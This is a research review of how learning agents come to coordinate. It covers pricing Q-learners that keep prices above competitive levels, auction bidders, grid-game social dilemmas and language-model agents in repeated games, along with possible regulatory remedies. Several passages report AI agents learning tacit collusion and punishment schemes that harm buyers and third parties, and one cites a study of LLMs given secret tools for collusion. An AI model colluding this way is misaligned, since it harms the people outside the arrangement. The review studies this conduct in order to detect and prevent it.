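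This wouldn't happen in every market. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' lower-cost settings, agents with the limited state did not learn to earn high profits. In the settings where they did, their profits fell when they continued learning with a new partner. A regulator considering such a restriction would therefore need to test it under the market's costs and demand, both during training and after a change of partner.

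### Different causes need different remedies

Buyers in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulated market pay about 20% more than the competitive price whether or not punishment keeps the price high, but the cause affects what a regulator should look for. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' pricing software and test it in a simulated market. If each program has a general punishment rule, testing it alone might reveal the rule. If the high price depends on a particular pair of programs, one tested with an unfamiliar partner could look almost competitive, so the authority would have to test it with the program it actually competes against.

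Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that new competitors, changes of partner or retraining would break up coordination between agents that no longer learn. Agents that keep learning can rebuild it over tens of thousands of rounds. 40,000 rounds take about four weeks if prices change every minute and more than four years if they change every hour. How much buyers gain from a disruption therefore depends heavily on how often prices change.

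Agents may also learn to handle repeated disruption. In another experiment by Calvano and colleagues, a competitor entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit gain fell to just under 60%, a much smaller drop than the initial one after a rematch. These agents had trained with the competitor coming and going and could see whether it was present, so they could learn different prices for when it was there and when it wasn't.

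If high prices last because agents never try profitable price cuts, counterfactual updating addresses the cause directly. It would do less against an effective punishment scheme, since an agent that evaluated a price cut correctly would still find it unprofitable. Among Asker and colleagues' patient agents with memory, counterfactual updating lowered prices but did not make them competitive, so both causes may have contributed.

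## How does what agents see of each other, and when, change coordination?

Giving agents less information about each other reduces coordination in some simulated markets but raises profits in others. It should reduce coordination because a seller can respond to a rival's price cut only if it finds out about the cut. Profits can rise instead partly because agents also use information to work out what other actions would have earned. A platform could limit information by hiding rivals' prices, releasing them only as averages, or making sellers change prices at different moments.

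### Sellers that change prices at different moments

In the Calvano market both sellers set prices at the same moment, and in Klein's market they take strict turns. Online shops usually do neither, so Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller update its price at random times. Each price stays in force until that seller's next update, and profit accrues continuously. When one seller updates, the other updates at the same instant with probability q, so timing ranges from fully staggered at q = 0 to always simultaneous at q = 1.

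For stateless agents, timing largely determines the outcome. Agents that move at the same time and rarely explore earn more than the competitive profit. At q = 0 they earn roughly the competitive profit, and the 20-price grid alone can produce a profit gain of 0.043. Very frequent exploration raises profits again at any q, but only because random prices are mostly high.

Stateless agents normally return to high prices because their estimates for the low price fall together, so both try the high price at about the same time. With staggered timing, one seller has to raise its price first. It earns less than before until its rival does the same, so it soon learns to return to the low price. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by training two agents with two prices for 100,000 simultaneous updates and then switching to staggered updates (q = 0). In the run they show, the agents had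 been alternating between high and low prices. After the switch, their estimates fell steadily and they charged the low price most of the time.

### Current prices and averages

The other two kinds of agent see either the rival's average price since their own last move or its current price. At q = 1 these are the same number, because the rival has charged only one price in the meantime. The difference appears when timing is staggered:

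| What the agent uses | Profit gain when sellers never move together (q = 0) | Profit gain when sellers always move together (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About competitive | Above competitive if exploration is rare |
| Own last price and rival's average price | Barely above random pricing | High |
| Own last price and rival's current price | Still very high | High |

Profits barely above those from random pricing are still higher than competitive profits. The price grid runs from 0.1 below the competitive price to 0.1 above the monopoly price, and by the demand formula, two sellers choosing from it at random have a profit gain of about 0.4. To earn that much while charging the same price, both would charge about 1.59, or 8% more than the competitive price. Averaging therefore removed much of the excess profit, but buyers would still overpay.

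Conjeaud and colleagues also looked for price wars by forcing price cuts on trained and untrained agents and tracking prices over the next 30 updates. They then used a clustering program to separate the two groups without labels. It consistently picked out trained agents that used current prices. With averages and staggered timing, trained agents' reactions were hardly distinguishable from those of untrained agents. This method can detect a regular response to a price cut, but it doesn't show whether the response makes every deviation unprofitable. The experiment also used only ten training runs for each value of q.

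Averages probably fail because they dilute a price cut. Suppose a rival charges 1.90 for three-quarters of the time between an agent's updates and then drops to 1.50. The average is 1.80, so the agent can't tell this recent cut from a steady price of 1.80, and it doesn't know which price it now faces. If it cuts its own price in response, the rival sees a diluted version of that cut too. With q = 0 and equally fast clocks, the rival gets at least one chance to change its price in half of all intervals, so the problem comes up often. An agent that sees the current price instead sees the full size of any cut still in force at its next update. Klein's sellers, who see the current price and take turns, also learn to coordinate.

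Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that platforms give sellers average prices instead of current ones, and suggest that random delays in price updates could weaken coordination. Averages seem more dependable than delays only if sellers cannot collect current prices themselves. A seller can undermine random delays by watching its rival's website and repricing whenever the rival does, which pushes q back towards 1. A surge in demand that triggers both programs has the same effect. A platform that processes all price changes could control the timing directly. Shoppers also need current prices, so Conjeaud and colleagues suggest regulating how sellers collect them instead of hiding them from everyone.

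### When sellers see only the market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested sellers that never observe each other's choices. Two sellers make the same product at no cost and choose how much to produce. The market price is the demand level minus their total output, and demand in each round is either 290 or 310, with equal probability. Competing sellers each produce 100 and earn 10,000 on average, while sellers in a perfect cartel would each produce 75 and earn 11,250. An agent that sees only the last market price can't be sure whether a low price came from weak demand or from a rival that produced too much.

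The researchers compared these agents with others that saw both sellers' last outputs, and repeated the comparison with demand fixed:

| What the agent sees | Profit gain, fixed demand | Profit gain, random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the last market price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Calzolari and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers the profit gain by about 9 percentage points. Random demand lowers the gain by 13.4 points for agents that see only the price and by 4.4 points for agents that see both outputs, and their estimate is the difference between the two. But a regulator who hid outputs would be doing so in a market where demand was already random, so the relevant drop is from 79.7% to 76.3%, or about 3.5 points.

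These percentages look high partly because the available outputs run from 70 to 105, and two sellers choosing among them at random would have a profit gain of about 66%. The agents still reached the final result by learning. Their starting tables favour the largest output, and two sellers producing 105 each would have a profit gain of −44%.

In a further, more convincing test, Calzolari and colleagues widened the range of outputs to 60–125 and used five demand levels from 250 to 350. Random outputs would give a profit gain of only 21% in this setting. Agents that saw only the price reached 72%, and agents that saw both outputs reached 84%. Hiding outputs therefore has a larger effect when demand is noisier, but most of the coordination remains.

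An agent with one round of memory can run a price war that lasts several rounds and then ends. On average, the agents learned to raise output gradually as the last price fell. A rule such as "produce a lot whenever the price was low" would fail, because the extra output would keep the price low and the war would never stop. In a hypothetical example with demand at 300, two sellers each produce 80, plus 0.45 for every unit by which the last price fell short of 140. They settle at 80 each and a price of 140. If one of them produces 100 for a round, the price falls to 120. Both then produce 89 and the price recovers to 122, then 88.1 and 123.8, and so on. Each response is slightly milder than the last, so the last price indicates how far the punishment has gone. The seller that expanded gains 800 in the first round and loses about 1,850 afterwards, at a discount factor of 0.95.

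The same rule also starts a price war after a round of weak demand, even though nobody has deviated. These wars reduce the sellers' profits, but without them a seller could produce extra output and blame the result on weak demand.

### Why seeing less can help sellers coordinate

With fixed demand, the agents that saw only the market price earned more than those that saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that this is because a smaller table is easier to learn and simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate on. When demand is fixed, a table based on the market price has 435 entries, while one based on both outputs has 3,375. With the same exploration schedule, agents make nearly eight times as many random choices per entry in the smaller table.

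Other results from the same market support the learning explanation. Remembering two prices instead of one left the profit gain at 75.7%, and remembering three, which requires a table of about 760,000 entries, reduced it to 64.5%. Adding sellers reduced the profit gain less than in the Calvano market, to 72.7% with three sellers and 66.6% with four. The table for market prices grows slowly as sellers join because it needs a row for each price level rather than for each combination of outputs.

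A regulator that hides individual choices could therefore make coordination easier to learn, especially if demand is stable. Another reason for caution is that Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents, which saw only their own last price, kept earning high profits after a change of partner. By contrast, when Calzolari and colleagues rematched the agents that saw only the market price, the profit gain fell from about 75% to 40%, though it passed 60% again within a few thousand rounds.

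### Seeing demand

Sellers may also observe the state of the market. The economists Rotemberg and Saloner argued in 1986 that this makes collusion harder in booms, because undercutting a rival wins more customers today while the future punishment stays the same. Patient sellers can still charge more in booms, but less patient ones have to lower boom prices to remove the temptation to undercut.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tested whether Q-learners behave this way. Two sellers with no costs offer identical products and choose from 11 prices between 0 and 5. At price p, buyers purchase 6 − p units in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, all from the cheaper seller. Slumps and booms are equally likely, and both sellers observe which one they are in before setting prices. The monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom, while the competitive price is 0 or 0.5 in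 both.

In 79% of runs, sellers with a discount factor of 0.96 charged more in booms than in slumps. In those runs their prices averaged 2.14 in slumps and 3.13 in booms, and they earned 72% of the monopoly profit. With a discount factor of 0.66, the most common pattern was to charge less in booms, with prices averaging 1.44 in slumps and 0.77 in booms. These sellers earned 33% of the monopoly profit, not far above the 22% they would earn if both always charged 0.5.

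Ye considers the results consistent with the theory, and their general pattern is. But the theory predicts lower prices in booms only for discount factors between 0.5 and about 0.58 in this market. At 0.66, fully rational sellers could have sustained the monopoly price in both states, so the agents needed much more patience than the theory requires.

Ye then removed parts of the agents' memory while still letting them see current demand:

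| What the agent remembers | More expensive in booms (discount factor 0.96) | Cheaper in booms (0.66) | Same price always (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prices and last demand | 78.8% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Last prices only | 44.8% | 51.7% | 42.1% |
| Last demand only | 78.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Nothing | 79.7% | 0% | 100% |

When sellers couldn't see past prices, the less patient ones lowered their prices to the competitive level, but how often patient sellers charged more in booms barely changed. The percentages don't measure how high those prices were, but the competitive price is the same in both states, so competition gives sellers no reason to charge more in a boom. Patient agents apparently don't need to see past prices to avoid competing. This fits Xu and Zhao's result that a high discount factor keeps inflating stateless agents' estimates for unprofitable low prices.

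Remembering the last round's demand helps an agent interpret its rival's price, although a rational seller could ignore that demand because it doesn't help predict the next round's. Without it, the agent can't tell whether a rival that charged a low price was undercutting or adjusting to the market. Ye suggests that this ambiguity pushes agents towards charging the same price in every state.

When only one seller could see demand, the less patient sellers always ended at the competitive price of 0.5. The uninformed seller could not tell whether its rival was responding to demand or trying to undercut it. When the sellers were patient, the uninformed one usually kept its price fixed while the informed one varied its price with demand. The informed seller earned 10.7% more, so a firm with patient software would have a reason to buy better demand data even if its rival had none.

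In an earlier version of the paper, Ye also tested a market where neither seller had demand information. The sellers earned slightly more than when both had it: 7.02 against 6.92 per round at a discount factor of 0.96, and 3.63 against 3.38 at 0.76. With one informed seller, profits at 0.76 fell to 1.92, which suggests that unequal information harms coordination in this market more than a shared lack of information does.

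### Telling bidders the winning bid

Auctions are the clearest case in which more information reduces coordination. The agents are bidders, and the third party is the auctioneer, who earns less if they all bid low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two stateless Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Competition should push both bids to 0.95 whether the winner pays its own bid (a first-price auction) or the second-highest bid (a second-price auction). After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction but only 0.24 in the first-price auction.

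Suppose both bidders in a first-price auction bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing and tries other bids, until eventually both may bid 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, less than it remembers earning at 0.30, so both drift back down. Higher bids can also win, but the winner earns most by bidding just above its rival, which keeps both bids close together and low. In a second-price auction, a bidder that beats a bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to stay close to its rival, so the next time the two bids match, they tend to be higher.

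Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. They found that competitive bidding doesn't require a bid that is best whatever the rival does, a feature of second-price auctions that might make them easier to learn. Auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids have no such bid, but they also became competitive when the second-highest bid had most of the weight. Limiting exploration to neighbouring bids changed little, so the difference doesn't come from how many higher bids are profitable. When the researchers made exploration favour low bids, bidders in second-price auctions also ended up below the competitive level, which supports their account.

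They then gave first-price bidders the rival's bid after each auction and had them use it for counterfactual updating. Bids rose to about 0.90. When the rival bids 0.35, a bidder can now calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it sharply lowers its estimate for 0.30 and stops trying to return to that bid. The information affects bidding only through the learning rule, so a stateless bidder that received the same data but updated only the bid it had made would behave exactly as before.

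When Google's Ad Manager switched from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling buyers the minimum bid they would have needed to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their result. The change shows that such feedback is practical, but not that it raised revenue or that Google provided it for that purpose.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low first-price revenue to specific implementations of symmetric Q-learning agents. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) varied many features of the auction and the algorithms together and found that feedback raised revenue slightly on average, with a coefficient of 0.018. The coefficient for its interaction with the reserve price, the lowest bid the auctioneer accepts, was −0.022. The two coefficients suggest that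 feedback adds almost nothing when the reserve price is at its higher setting. The effect also depended on how bidders explored and updated their estimates.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that feedback could backfire, because bidders might switch to algorithms that store recent bids as their state, which would let them take turns winning or punish a rival for bidding too much. They did not test such bidders. Delaying the feedback might reduce this risk by slowing retaliation. Bidders could still use late reports for counterfactual updating, provided rivals' bids don't change much in the meantime.

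## What changes when cooperation takes many steps, as in sequential social dilemmas?

A seller in the Calvano market cooperates or defects by choosing one price. Fishing crews, by contrast, have to travel, wait and keep out of each other's way, and only their behaviour over a whole season shows whether they are limiting their catch. Researchers study this kind of cooperation in sequential social dilemmas, simple video games in which agents move around a grid and take many steps to cooperate or defect.

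Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced two such games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Agents have eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam. Each agent sees a window of 16 by 21 squares, reaching 15 squares ahead and ten to either side. A table can't hold every picture that might appear in this window, so a neural network estimates the value of each action. The agents choose actions from the current picture alone, so they can respond to something a partner did earlier only if its effects are still visible.

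No single step counts as cooperation, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies. They train some agents in conditions that produce peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that produce aggression, then pair them in every combination and average the rewards. This gives the same four payoffs, R, S, T and P, as the two-price game. The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation yields more reward than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other, and if agents have some reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, like the two-price game.

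### Tagging and hunting

In Gathering, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward directly, but the agent that fired can then collect all the apples while the other is out. Peaceful harvesting therefore counts as cooperation and frequent firing as defection.

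In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Hunting together counts as cooperation.

Leibo and colleagues varied both the games and the agents:

| Change | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer apples | More tagging | – |
| Longer absence after a tag | More tagging | – |
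| Larger bonus or radius for joint captures | – | More joint hunting |
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

In both Gathering and Wolfpack, the larger network helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering this was tagging, which requires aiming at a moving rival, whereas an agent can collect apples while largely ignoring the other agent. In Wolfpack it was hunting together, because that takes coordination and a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

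Patience made agents less cooperative in Gathering, whereas sellers in the Calvano market needed a high discount factor to keep prices high. Suppose an agent that tags another gives up one apple now to gain three extra apples 20 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, those three apples are worth 2.45 apples now, so tagging is worthwhile. At 0.9, they are worth only 0.36. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to tag, because a single agent could not collect them all.

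### What a beam can enforce

The beam in Gathering lets an agent exclude a rival. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a beam that fines the rival instead. A successful shot reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Five agents, each seeing a 15 by 15 window, played two games.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by. An empty square has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three are nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one, so the average wait is 20, 50 or 200 steps. If none are nearby, no apple grows back. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns the cleaner no reward.

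A fine of 50 is a strong deterrent against taking an apple worth 1, since even a 2% risk of being fined cancels the gain. Yet ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games, even though they could fine each other with the beam. An agent loses 1 each time it fires, and the benefit goes mostly to others, so it had little reason to fire.

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a reason to fine others by making some of them averse to inequality. Such an agent loses reward in proportion to how far its recent earnings fall behind another agent's, and loses much less for being ahead. At the best settings, an agent that is 10 points behind one of four others loses 12.5 points per step. If it fines that agent, it loses 1 point and closes the gap. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. But fines destroyed a large share of the group's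 earnings, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for being behind.

Fining did not solve Cleanup, because it can discourage an agent from overeating without teaching it to clean. A dislike of getting more reward than others did work, but most of the group had to share it. Two of the five agents then did most of the cleaning.

A fining beam can also make things much worse. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested inequality-averse agents that could see each other's rewards in a seven-agent version of Harvest with the same fines. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired the beam at one another, and their combined return averaged −1,935 per episode.

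The beam was always available in these experiments, so they don't show how the same agents would behave without it. Hughes and colleagues did restrict other actions while checking that their games were dilemmas. They produced cooperators without any punishment by stopping some agents from picking apples where few were left. The closest equivalent in pricing would be a limit on which prices an agent can charge.

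The layout of the map also affects what a beam can enforce. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, compared three versions of Harvest with seven agents, using a design from Pérolat and colleagues (2017) for one of them. Two versions put the apples in rooms that agents can defend by zapping intruders, who then reappear elsewhere. The researchers also varied how much each agent's reward depended on what the others earned:

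| Map | Only own reward counts | Others' rewards count a quarter as much | Half as much | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 420 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 136 | 292 | 342 |

Defensible rooms made almost no difference to purely selfish agents. They made the biggest difference when agents cared slightly about each other, with returns in rooms with one entrance reaching 2.7 times those in the open field. The beam may not explain this gain, though, because walls also slow down an agent that strips one room and has to find its way into the other.

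### Does seeing more of the map help?

Most experiments can't show the effect of window size because they keep it fixed. Guo and colleagues, for example, use an 11 by 11 window in all nine of their games. Direct comparisons appear to be rare, but Mohamed and colleagues made one in a five-agent version of Cleanup, where agents saw either the whole map or a 15 by 15 window.

The agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same predictions to estimate other agents' rewards from what they observe. Benevolent agents favour actions that are followed by gains for the rest of the group. Inequality-averse agents compare everyone's rewards and also estimate how much reward another agent can expect from its current position. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off even though apples will soon grow for it.

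The table shows the group's total return per episode, almost all of it from apples:

| Agents | Whole map | Small window | Small window with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, estimating others' rewards | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Benevolent, seeing others' rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Inequality-averse, estimating others' rewards | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

These columns do not isolate the effect of the window, because Mohamed and colleagues also retuned the agents for the smaller window and trained them for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. These changes probably explain why benevolent agents that could see rewards did 24% better when they saw less of the map.

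The collapse in the bottom row has a clearer cause. The look-ahead estimated the value of another agent's position from a small, unfamiliar patch of map, and the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Their reward predictions were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111. Agents that saw true rewards reached 573 without it and 0 with it, although their other settings also differed.

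Hiding rewards, by contrast, hardly mattered. Mohamed and colleagues found that one kind of benevolent agent, when it could see the whole map, earned 1,530 if it saw others' rewards and 1,512 if it had to estimate them. The estimates worked well because every agent earned the same amount for the same event. Similarly, a seller that knows the demand, sees its rival's price and has similar costs can work out roughly what the rival earns, so hiding profits alone would conceal little.

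### What do agents do with a longer memory?

The agents in the right-hand column also have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Memory raised all three returns in Cleanup. In Harvest, however, benevolent agents that estimated rewards earned 646 without memory and 482 with it, and doubling the training time barely helped. Since the researchers tuned agents with and without memory separately, using only two runs per setting, these differences are suggestive at best.

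Memory also helps an agent judge how cooperative its partner is. In a grid game, an agent can't play tit-for-tat by copying its partner's last move, because it can tell little from one step about whether the partner is cooperating. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to estimate a partner's cooperativeness from recent play. Their agent then mixes a cooperative policy with a selfish one so that it is slightly more cooperative than its partner appears to be. It cooperated with copies of itself and avoided exploitation by selfish opponents.

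Agents can learn to model their partners without a separate detector if their training makes it worthwhile. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, a 2025 study of agents in a shared cooking task, reports that agents' memory contained the most information about a partner's abilities when they had trained with many partners and could influence what those partners did. The memory of agents that trained with many partners but lacked this influence contained less of this information than that of agents trained with a single partner.

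The same condition matters for cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game without a grid. Agents could use the full history of each 100-round episode. They learned to cooperate when they played half their episodes against other learning agents and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. When they trained only with another learner, or when the researchers told them whom they were facing, they learned to defect, even though their memory was just as long.

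Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. An agent that faces many unknown partners learns to identify each one and adapt during the episode. Its partner can exploit this by making cooperation the agent's best reply, even on unequal terms. When both agents try this, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Telling agents who their partner is removes the need to adapt, so this process never starts. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), whose method explicitly accounts for the partner's learning, also reports cooperation among agents with long histories, including in a game that required coordination over many steps. For language models, by contrast, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports less cooperation once the history grows beyond a short window.

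Some agents keep information from one episode to the next. In Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues tested, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave and collect 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Without a record of earlier episodes, the same three agents pulled the lever every time. The researchers then gave each agent a running average of everyone's past returns and reduced the reward for further gains for any agent that had been ahead.

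With this record, inequality-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, compared with none before. The worst-off agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining 1.27, but the group's total fell to about 13. The record showed who had benefited in the past, but the agents had no way to agree on who should take the next loss. Each pulled the lever first about 35% of the time, and exactly three did so in only 18% of episodes, as expected if they chose independently.

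In these runs, the record changed only the rewards used for learning. Benevolent agents that could also see their own standing when choosing an action did no better, with a total of 13.53 compared with 13.52 for those that could not. This is a fairly direct test of memory across episodes, although it covers only three runs. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) sets up a similar test for language-model agents, which play five trials on the same map and keep written notes from one trial to the next.

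### Who loses when the agents cooperate?

When agents in Harvest leave apples to regrow or agents in Cleanup clear the river, only members of the group can lose by it. A high total harvest doesn't mean that every member benefited. In Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Cleanup group, which harvested 1,530 apples, the two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing.

Wolfpack is closer to collusion, because the wolves gain at the prey's expense. A larger bonus, a wider capture radius, more stored experience and a larger network all encouraged the wolves to hunt together. But a lone wolf can also catch the prey, and Leibo and colleagues measured the wolves' cooperation but not how much worse off it left the prey.

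In a zero-sum game the harm is explicit, because the players' payoffs always add up to zero. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies games where two players could gain by working together against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other. A hypothetical example:

| Choices of the two potential allies | Payoffs to the allies | Payoff to the third player |
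|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −6 |
| One betrays the other | 4, 0 | −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | −2 |

Collusive pricing has the same structure, with buyers as the third player. The third player is best off when the alliance fails. The alliance study treats that failure as a problem to solve, on the grounds that independent learners in social dilemmas end up defecting. That claim is too sweeping. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, two out of five pairs learned win-stay-lose-shift, which kept both sellers at the high price, so the third player can't rely on learning agents to defect.

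Researchers can also change alliances by giving agents new actions. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers language models secret tools in Cleanup and in a card game called Liar's Bar, and examines whether the models adopt the tools and how this affects the other players. It defines collusion by the resulting payoffs, regardless of what the agents intended. Calvano and colleagues' definition requires a reward-punishment scheme, so it would miss an alliance that harms others without using such a scheme.

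### What carries over to pricing?

Punishing a rival takes a much smaller sacrifice in Harvest than in a typical market. The target of a fine loses 50 times as much as the agent that fires the beam. In the two-price game, each seller loses 0.115 in a round at the low price, so the punisher loses as much as its target. A general price cut also hits every competitor, whereas a beam hits only one. Pricing software could come closer to this kind of targeting if it could cut prices only on the products or in the areas where one rival competes. A designer worried about collusion therefore has reason to be careful about such targeted actions, although the grid experiments did not test them in a market.

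Keeping the same partner may matter in both settings. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports that pricing agents charge more when they do so. Weis and colleagues' results suggest that variety among training partners also matters, but their agents played a two-action game, so pricing agents may not respond the same way.

The effects of patience and network size do not transfer directly, because they depend on what agents have to learn. Charging a high price takes no skill, but sharing an orchard or hunting together can take a lot. The failure of self-interested agents to cooperate in Harvest and Cleanup is therefore weak evidence that self-interested sellers will fail to keep prices high. Sellers have a simpler task, and they have kept prices high without being programmed to care about their rivals' profits.

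## Does a longer history make language-model agents more cooperative?

A Q-learner that remembers more rounds has to fill in a larger table by trial and error. A language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more text, doesn't need a table. Researchers describe the game in a prompt and read the model's move from its reply. The prompt also lists the players' moves and payoffs from past rounds, so a longer history can immediately change the model's next move, with no training during the game.

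A two-player game with two actions per player has about 10^48 possible histories of 80 rounds. A Q-learner could never try them all, but a language model can respond to any of them using tendencies it learned in training. These tendencies vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the full history in the prompt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's.

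### From no history to 80 rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues varied the length of the history in *The Memory Curse*. They tested seven open models, which anyone can download, in four games:

| Game | Cooperative move | Payoff each if all cooperate | Payoff each if all defect | Best payoff from defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Public goods game (three players) | Put 1 point in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
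| Traveller's dilemma | Claim 5, the highest of four possible claims | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust game | Cooperate | 10 | 4 | 20 |

In the traveller's dilemma, both players receive the lower of their two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2.

Copies of the same model played each other for 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. The prompt listed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, gave a 99% chance of another round, and asked the agent to maximise its long-run total. Agents wrote out brief reasoning before each move. The table shows how often they cooperated in some of the 28 combinations of model and game:

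| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
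| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Without any history, most agents defected in the public goods and trust games. One or two rounds of history usually brought much more cooperation, but cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations. Liu and colleagues classify the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

Both categories are loose. Nine of the ten immune combinations fall below 95% cooperation when there is no history, and two of them also do so at other lengths. Among the 18 that declined, the drop between two rounds of history and 80 ranges from 3 to 85 percentage points. Still, average cooperation across all 28 combinations fell from 77% with two rounds to 50% with 80.

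The measure also exaggerates some declines, because only the highest claim counts as cooperation in the traveller's dilemma. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in that game fell from 89% with two rounds to 8% with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Since mutual defection gives 2 and full cooperation gives 5, the agents still got about two-thirds of the possible gain, probably because both usually claimed 4. GPT-OSS-20B's payoff fell to 2.17, close to the mutual-defection payoff.

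A two-round history can work like forgiveness, because a defection disappears from the prompt after two rounds. An 80-round history keeps the defection and any retaliation there for 80 rounds, so early mistakes can have lasting effects. In the public goods game, the standard deviation between runs of Llama-4-Scout-17B rose from 0.2 percentage points with two rounds of history to 24 with 80, although three runs are too few to measure this well.

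How much one mistake matters also depends on the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after one bad interaction, even if the other player later cooperates. But Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reports that models adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a player has reason to forgive a single defection if it knows its partner sometimes makes mistakes.

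### Length or content?

A long prompt might reduce cooperation simply because models have trouble using so much text. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of both players cooperating. Only the last two rounds were real. The right-hand column shows the result next to cooperation with ordinary histories:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
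|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

Length alone can't explain the decline, because all five models cooperated more when the same number of rounds had better content. They also cooperated more with this long history than with a short real one. A long history therefore seems to strengthen whatever pattern it contains, including cooperation.

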